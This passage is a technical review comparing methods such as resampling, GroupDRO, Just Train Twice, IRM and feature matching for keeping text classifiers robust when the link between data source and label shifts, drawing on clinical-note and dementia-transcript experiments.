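| Mask | Weights set to zero in the dementia classifier |
|---|---|
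| Intersection: changed most for both tasks | 3 |
| Difference: changed most for gender only | 4, 5 |
| Union of these two masks | 3, 4, 5 |

The method leaves the final classification layer out of the comparison because that layer changes a lot in any task. A companion method, the Extended Confounding Filter, further trains the finished dementia classifier to predict gender. It unfreezes one more layer at a time, from the top down, and zeroes the 15% of weights that change most in each weight matrix.

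The "speech" in the experiments is transcribed text. In one dataset, from DementiaBank, 290 people, 183 of them women, describe a picture. The other, from the Carolinas Conversation Collection, has 394 interview transcripts from 70 people. Sheng and colleagues first found that BERT's AUPRC differed between men and women by 0.055 on the original DementiaBank data and 0.068 on balanced data. They take this as evidence of confounding by gender, but the evidence is weak, because balanced data has no link between gender and dementia for the model to learn, and dementia may be harder to detect in one group's transcripts.

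The resampling experiments are more informative. In one, 17% of women and 83% of men in the training set had dementia, and the test set reversed these rates. Zeroing 10% of the weights with the intersection mask reduced the gap in false-positive rates between men and women from 0.23 to 0.03, while AUPRC fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. False-positive rates cover only healthy speakers, so a gap of zero would satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y for negative examples but not necessarily for positive ones.

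These numbers come from few people. Each test set had 150 transcripts, 75 of them from healthy speakers. When the rates were reversed, only 12 or 13 of those 75 were from women. The experiment needed 750 transcripts for training, validation and testing but drew them from a pool of 290, so many were duplicates. Sheng and colleagues say that the duplicates may weaken their findings, which should be replicated with larger datasets.

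The results from different masks indicate how far gender and dementia share weights. The union mask, which removes every weight that changed a lot for gender, performed worse than either of the masks it combines. Sheng and colleagues interpret the trade-off between AUPRC and the false-positive gap as a sign that the two tasks are entangled. In the layer-by-layer method, masking upper layers did little harm and sometimes improved AUPRC, but masking even a small share of the word-embedding weights changed performance drastically.

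Some of that damage may come from zeroing the weights, which erases their pretrained values as well as the changes made in fine-tuning. Resetting them to their pretrained values would undo only the fine-tuning, and comparing the two methods would show how much of the lost performance came from removing gender information.

### Cues that carry both label and source

The name of a homeless shelter in a clinical note can indicate both the hospital's region and the patient's housing status. Deleting all shelter names would hide the region but discard the evidence about housing. An encoder, unlike a method that only deletes cues, could keep most of this evidence by treating all shelter names as the same cue. The merged cue satisfies Φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y if the share of homeless patients' notes that name a shelter is the same at both hospitals, and so is the share of other patients' notes that do.

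Merging fails when a cue exists at only one source, like the toxicology line that only hospital B prints for drug users. If B prints it for every drug user and the 75% keyword is the only other cue, a model that uses the line is 100% accurate at B and 75% accurate at A, or 87.5% overall, whatever the hospitals' rates of drug abuse. In this case, removing source information lowers overall accuracy by 12.5 points without protecting against provenance shift.

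Real text contains many weaker cues of this kind, such as a phrase that one hospital's doctors use mostly for drug users. Tan and colleagues acknowledged that separating label features from source features may be impossible in text. They also found gaps between sources in the feature space that methods such as MMD couldn't easily close.

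## Methods compared on the same tests

Trials of individual remedies used different datasets, models and sizes of shift, so their results can't be used to rank them. Tan and colleagues compared 18 methods, including ERM, on the six resampled datasets they had used to test ordinary training. They followed the same procedure, with 16 random combinations of settings and five seeds for each method and dataset. For a given seed, every method used the same subsample.

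All models were trained at log α = −0.6. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the link reversed (log α = +0.6), averaged over the three datasets with real sources and the three with attributes such as sex. The groups are the two sources or the two attribute values.

| Method | Main idea | Source datasets | Attribute datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downsampling | Discards examples from common label-source pairs | 0.65 | 0.62 |
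| Upsampling | Repeats examples from rare pairs | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| LISA | Mixes examples chosen by label and source | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on balanced data | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| IRM | Seeks one classifier that is optimal for every source | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| MMD | Matches the sources' features | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| CORAL | Matches the covariances of the features | 0.58 | 0.39 |
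| Dual Filter | Zeroes weights associated with the source | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mixup | Mixes random examples | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Just Train Twice | Gives more weight to a first model's errors | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| ERM | Minimises average loss | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GroupDRO | Minimises the loss of the worst group | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| CAD | Hides the source but keeps features informative | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Learning from Failure | Gives more weight to examples that a biased model finds hard | 0.57 | 0.40 |
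| DANN | Trains against a source classifier | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| CDANN | Does the same, with the label given | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Marginal transfer learning | Adds each source's average features to the input | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Fish | Aligns the sources' gradients | 0.56 | 0.37 |

The four best methods all weaken or remove the link between source and label during at least part of training. The other methods score within 0.04 of ERM, and with five seeds per dataset, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 are probably noise. Downsampling did well even though it discarded 60% of the training data, which left about 520 notes from SHAC. It also took no longer per training step than ERM, while Fish and Learning from Failure took more than twice as long.

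The results varied by dataset. On SHAC, CDANN and Just Train Twice matched the two resampling methods at 0.87. Learning from Failure scored close to the resampling methods on MIMIC-Location (0.45 against 0.47) but below ERM on SHAC (0.77 against 0.83). A coin flip would also score about 0.47 on MIMIC-Location, because the metric takes the worse of two group scores and each group has only about 170 test notes. Balancing reduced the harm from the source on that dataset but did not produce a useful predictor of death.

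Tan and colleagues left back-door adjustment out of the main comparison because it isn't meant for networks in which every layer trains on the task. They report separate scores for five datasets, using default settings without tuning.

| Dataset | ERM | Back-door adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| HateSpeech | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| MultiNLI | 0.36 | 0.33 |
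| CivilComments | 0.51 | 0.38 |

A network that ignored the added source variable should do about as well as ERM, so the low score on SHAC suggests that something disrupted training. The evidence for recommending back-door adjustment therefore comes from the earlier studies, in which researchers trained simple classifiers on fixed text representations.

### Whether ERM learns less about the label

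A model could fail after a reversal because it never learned the label cues, or because it learned them but added a misleading amount to the score of every example from a given source. AUPRC helps to tell these apart. Tan and colleagues computed it on all test examples together and within each source, averaging the results from the two sources. Adding the same amount to every score from one source changes the first measure but not the second.

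After the swap in the two-hospital example, a model that uses both the 75% keyword and the hospital ranks notes within each hospital in the same order as a model that uses only the keyword. The top two rows of the table are calculated from this example, and the other rows are averages from the toolkit experiments with the link reversed.

| Model | AUPRC, sources pooled | AUPRC within each source |
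|---|---|---|
| Example: keyword and hospital | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Example: keyword alone | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| ERM, source datasets | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Upsampling, source datasets | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Downsampling, source datasets | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| ERM, attribute datasets | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Upsampling, attribute datasets | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Downsampling, attribute datasets | 0.71 | 0.69 |

In the real results, as in the example, balancing greatly improved the pooled ranking but barely changed the ranking within sources. On HateSpeech, downsampling raised pooled AUPRC from 0.69 to 0.80 and lowered within-source AUPRC from 0.73 to 0.71. So ERM seems to learn roughly as much about the label as balanced training does, and most of its extra error after a reversal seems to come from an offset between the sources.

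In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing only the final classifier's training raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points, while balancing only the features' training lowered it by 0.3 points. The features already contained cues to the label, but the final classifier weighted them badly.

Within-source AUPRC somewhat compresses the differences between models, though, because 80% of the examples in one source are positive after the reversal, so even a random ranking scores 0.80 there. SHAC may be an exception, since upsampling raised within-source AUPRC from 0.92 to 0.96, although ERM's score varied by about 0.03 between seeds.

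If the offset explanation is right, correcting the model's log odds should work without retraining. In the example, subtracting ln 4 from the log odds of every note from A and adding ln 4 to those from B leaves only the keyword's contribution, which raises accuracy from 20% to 75%. A real network may be overconfident, so the constants would have to be fitted on validation data in which all four label-source pairs count equally. Tan and colleagues didn't try this. Their set-up assumes that the source is unknown at test time, but a source classifier could often predict it. If the corrected ERM models performed as well as downsampling, that would confirm that the offset was the main problem.

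### Choosing settings while the old link still holds

Tan and colleagues conclude that methods for learning invariant features bring small and inconsistent gains. But they chose each method's settings and checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on validation data with log α = −0.6, where using the source still helps. The example shows how this choice affects a method with an adjustable penalty.

| Validation measure | Keyword and hospital | Keyword alone |
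|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the worse hospital | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the worse label | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy on the worst label-source pair | 0% | 75% |

Suppose a strong penalty makes a model use only the keyword, while a weak one lets it use the hospital as well. A researcher who goes by the first row, as Tan and colleagues did, will choose the weak penalty and get a model close to ERM. Upsampling and downsampling have no comparable strength to tune. The searches for these two methods covered only the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so no choice of settings could turn the balancing off.

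The published settings fit this concern. CDANN's penalty weight rounds to zero on MIMIC-SubpopBench and MultiNLI, as does DANN's on MultiNLI. CAD's is 0.001 or less on every dataset, and MMD's is at or near the bottom of its permitted range on five of the six. Some of these low values could be luck, because the search tried only 16 random combinations of settings and a combination may have won because of its learning rate.

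IRM usually starts with a weak penalty and switches to the full one after a set number of steps. On four of the six datasets, the chosen switching point came after training ended. On SHAC, for example, training lasted 500 steps and the switch would have come at step 3,211. IRM's scores on those four datasets are therefore weak evidence about how well the full penalty works.

Choosing settings by accuracy on the worst label-source pair would avoid rewarding use of the source, but it requires enough notes in the rare pairs. MIMIC-Location has about 339 validation notes, with only 34 in each rare pair, so a pair's accuracy has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. Averaging the accuracies of the four pairs reduces the standard error to about 3 points. This average estimates accuracy on data where source and label are not linked, and it requires no data from after the shift.

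#### What happened to label conditioning

The toolkit's versions of MMD and CORAL match features across sources without using the label, a further handicap that better settings wouldn't fix.

CDANN conditions on the label, but it improved little on ERM. On the four datasets where its penalty weight was not close to zero, its worst-group accuracy was 0.04 higher than ERM's on SHAC, the same on MIMIC-Location, 0.06 lower on HateSpeech and 0.01 lower on CivilComments. This is the comparison's best evidence against invariance methods, but it comes from adversarial training, which has its own difficulties. Tan and colleagues didn't test the method that had worked in Veitch and colleagues' experiments, a conditional MMD penalty on predictions.

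### GroupDRO and Just Train Twice

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. The toolkit version treats each source as a group:

min over f, max over z: R_z(f),

where R_z is the average loss within source z. In practice, each group has a weight. After every step, the algorithm multiplies that weight by exp(η × the group's loss) and rescales the weights to add up to one, so that groups with higher losses count for more. The setting η controls how fast the weights change.

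Taking the worst case over sources doesn't discourage a model from using the source. These are the average log losses in the two-hospital training data:

| Predictor | At each hospital | Typical notes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and hospital | 0.42 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| Keyword alone | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

If the groups are hospitals, the worst-group loss is 0.42 for the predictor that uses the hospital and 0.56 for the one that uses only the keyword, so GroupDRO selects the first. Both hospitals also have the same loss, so the group weights never change and GroupDRO is equivalent to ERM. If the groups are label-source pairs, the worst-group loss rises to 1.28 for the predictor that uses the hospital but stays at 0.56 for the keyword-only predictor, so GroupDRO selects the keyword-only predictor.

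GroupDRO and ERM have equal average scores in the toolkit comparison, as expected from this argument. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines a group as a pair of label and attribute, which is the more common definition. The toolkit results don't show how GroupDRO would do under provenance shift with groups defined this way. Large networks also complicate GroupDRO, because once a network fits every training example, all the groups have almost no loss and there is no worst group left to improve. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which GroupDRO needed strong regularisation for this reason.

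Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't require source labels for the training examples. It briefly trains a model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model with each of the first model's training errors counted λ times. If the first model predicts from the hospital alone, its errors are the 400 exceptions among the 2,000 notes. With λ = 4, each rare pair then counts as 200 × 4 = 800 notes, the same as each common pair, so JTT gives the same weighting as balancing.

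JTT depends on the first model misclassifying the exceptions to the link between source and label. If that model has already learned some label cues, its errors will also include notes that are hard to classify for other reasons. If it has memorised the exceptions, its errors won't include them. JTT's average scores were 0.58 and 0.38, almost the same as ERM's, so its first models probably didn't isolate the exceptions well.

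### Earlier benchmarks

The toolkit extends DomainBed, a testbed for domain generalisation, where the test data come from domains absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine methods on seven image datasets, using 45,900 trained networks. No method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. The published version covers fourteen methods and reaches the same conclusion.

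Six of the seven datasets mainly test new visual styles or scenes. Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, is closer to provenance shift because the link between colour and label changes between domains. How settings were chosen greatly affected the results on this dataset. The table shows accuracy in the test domains.

| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM | MMD | CDANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
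| Validation data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.8% | 51.9% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 42.6% | 31.1% |
| Validation data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 63.4% | 62.0% |

IRM looks no better than ERM in the first row and almost 12 points better in the last. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept the last row as a valid comparison, because in domain generalisation nobody has data from the test domain. In provenance shift, the sources stay the same, so researchers can resample or reweight their validation data to imitate a changed link, and can legitimately choose settings in a way that resembles the last row. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and most of the methods in the toolkit lack one.

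SubpopBench addresses a question closer to the toolkit's, because it defines groups as pairs of attribute and label. Across more than 10,000 trained models, Yang and colleagues found consistent gains over ERM for spurious correlations and rare labels, but little or no gain when some attributes were rare or absent from training. Knowing the attributes during training greatly helped methods designed to use them, such as GroupDRO. This supports the view that the toolkit's definition of groups limited GroupDRO's performance.

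One of the 12 datasets, CXRMultisite, has real hospitals as its sources. Yang and colleagues drew 90% of its pneumonia cases from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of its healthy patients from CheXpert. Based on the group sizes, about 13% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 0.2% of the CheXpert images show pneumonia, which gives a log α of about 1.85 with MIMIC-CXR as Z=1. In the main comparison, the methods had no information about which hospital an image came from, so they could balance only the labels. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 50.1% with ERM to 61.8% with the best method, which retrains the final classifier on data with balanced labels. Much of the gain may come from correcting for the rarity of pneumonia in this dataset rather than for the hospital.

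Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose models without knowing the attributes. Picking the model with the best accuracy on its worse label lowered worst-group accuracy by only 2.4 points on average, compared with choosing on the test set. On CXRMultisite the drop was 6.9 points, and it was at least 6.2 for all 14 criteria they tried. Choosing by worse-label accuracy would fail completely in the balanced design of the toolkit experiments, because a model that relies on the hospital is 80% accurate on both labels (see the earlier table) and would score higher than one that relies on the keyword.

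### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons of robust methods still usually assume that the validation data has group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) follows DomainBed's random search and notes that every method it compares, including those trained without group information, uses that information to choose the final model. *ProME* (2026) infers groups for training but uses the true groups, defined by both label and attribute, for validation. These comparisons favour robust methods more than the toolkit's did, because their selection rule penalises a model that fails on the exceptions.

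GroupDRO and DFR rank differently on small datasets than in the toolkit comparison. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), most training sets had only 800 examples, and GroupDRO generally corrected biased models better than DFR. Methods that use explanations of a model's predictions to correct it improved both average and worst-group accuracy much more. In the toolkit comparison, DFR beat GroupDRO by 0.03 on the source datasets and 0.14 on the attribute datasets. How groups were defined could explain some of this disagreement, and so could the difference between fine-tuning a text model and repairing an already biased model.

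Balancing has held up better. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) still describes resampling as a simple and effective baseline, but it cites work in which exactly equal groups were not the best choice, possibly because some groups are harder to learn and need more examples. The toolkit comparison tested only exact balance, so other changes to the training data might score higher than downsampling did.

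*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) supports the finding that feature matching performs poorly. On three image benchmarks with spurious correlations, most existing methods generalised poorly and some did worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that methods such as DANN and MMD match whole input distributions, which can align backgrounds or colours instead of the features that determine the label. Its own method, which prepares for a range of plausible target distributions, improved accuracy over ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but by only 6.6% on Colored MNIST. This method also had access to a small amount of unlabelled data from the target domain, which the methods in the toolkit comparison did not have.
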